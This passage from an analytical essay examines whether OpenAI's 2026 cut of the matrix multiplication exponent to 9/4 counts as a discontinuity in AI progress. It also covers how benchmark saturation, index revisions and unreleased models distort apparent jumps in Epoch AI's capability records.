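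The period from 1990 is therefore the fairest baseline for what researchers could expect from the method they were using, and on that baseline the jump was large and robust. Even "1,000 years" overstates what the old method could do, because at the 1990–2024 rate it would have reached its limit of 2.3078 after about 520 years and then stopped. The longer baseline measures how fast the exponent falls when researchers sometimes find new methods, and on that baseline October 2026 resembles the early 1980s.

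The new method starts from polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an independent proof that builds on one of OpenAI's constructions. When a computer has to multiply one polynomial, A, by a series of others, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, it instead multiplies A by the combinations P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, then shifts the results and adds them up. The middle terms cancel, leaving the first and last products with empty positions between them, where part of one more product fits.

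In this way c multiplications yield c + 2 results, one of them partial, at the price of making the polynomials slightly longer. Repeating the trick in many variables compounds the gain, and Pass shows that it can bring the exponent as close as anyone likes to

3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

When c is large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2, which is 9/4.

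| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 9 | 2.380 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 20 | 2.307 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

With c = 10 the method already beats every earlier record, and with c = 20 it passes the limit of the old method. If somebody had published the c = 10 version and others had improved it over several years, the same idea would have produced a much smoother record. The size of a jump thus depends partly on how completely its discoverers work out the idea before publishing. OpenAI did publish one intermediate step. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company announced a bound below 2.258 in late September and 9/4 on 2 October.

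Other researchers quickly re-derived the result. Besides Pass's proof, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm, and Maier describes two more papers that extend the bound to other number systems.

The measure most programmers care about did not jump. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning its fixed overhead is so large that it would save work only on tables far larger than any computer can hold. Even without that overhead, the lower exponent would reduce the work for two tables of 10,000 rows and columns by only a factor of about three.

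### A jump in a result and a jump in AI

The exponent in the October result measures what is known in mathematics, whoever found it, so it doesn't measure AI's progress. Two months earlier, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) had lowered the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 using another AI system. That system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, improves computer programs by trial and selection.

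The August improvement equaled about 1.3 years of progress at the 1990–2024 rate, so it was on trend. About 60% of the gain came from the team rewriting the laser method's central calculation to handle about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. The rest came from AlphaEvolve, which then improved the program that searched for the best values for those numbers.

The October cut was about 750 times as large as the one in August, but AI had not become 750 times as capable. Dupont and colleagues used AI to get more out of the old method, whose limit was already known, while OpenAI's system found a different method. Either result could have come from a system of almost any ability above some minimum. A single discovery is therefore a poor measure of ability, because a system gets no result below that minimum and the full result once it reaches it.

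Selection adds to the problem, because OpenAI released the bound as part of a large collection of machine-generated mathematics, and people remember the most dramatic results. Some of the tools in Pass's version date from around 1980, which suggests that mathematicians had been searching in the wrong place, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

A better test of AI would fix a list of open problems in advance, give each new model the same amount of time and computing power, and count how many it solves. A sharp rise in that count would be evidence of a jump in ability, particularly if the problems came from many fields and weren't chosen because they seemed close to being solved.

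### How the errors show

When a trend is based on only a few results, a single one can change whether a later result counts as a jump. An investigator can check for this by removing each earlier point in turn and recalculating, as Epoch AI's researchers did to find out which of their eight curves were close to the best. A discontinuity that remains whichever point is removed is much more convincing than AlexNet's, which depends heavily on the 2010 contest.

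As scores on a benchmark approach 100%, the curve flattens even if the models are improving as fast as before. When researchers replace the test with a harder one, scores start near zero and climb quickly, which can look like a sudden acceleration. A sign of this false slowdown is that scores flatten on one test while they keep rising on others of the same skill. A record can also reach a mathematical limit that even a far more capable system cannot beat. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof, with the exponent formalised in Lean, that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4.

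Changes to a benchmark are harder to spot when its name stays the same. Epoch AI recalculates its index as new results arrive, so old scores change. In the earlier analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. Shifts of about a point don't affect a trend of 14 points a year, but they could move Claude Fable 5.2 from the edge of the expected range to just inside or outside it. An investigator should take the old and new scores from the same version of the index.

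### Unreleased models and ChatGPT

A record that includes only public models can also exaggerate a jump, because companies keep some models to themselves. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, for example, GPT-3.5, the series behind ChatGPT, scores 118.6 and is dated March 2022. The best earlier model that outsiders could use was InstructGPT, which was released that January and scores 104.6. The 14-point gap would equal a little over two years of progress at the rate that models without reasoning improved after 2023.

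However, Microsoft and Nvidia had built a model that they never released. Epoch AI dates it to January 2022 and gives it a score of 110.0. Counting it reduces the gap to 8.6 points, or about 16 months of progress. Both figures are uncertain. The best scores before GPT-3.5 all fall within about three months of GPT-3.5, so there is no earlier trend to fit. The 90% range for GPT-3.5 is also 104 to 122, which includes the scores of the models it appears to have beaten.

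That step, whatever its size, appears in the index eight months before ChatGPT's release. The index has no new record in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.
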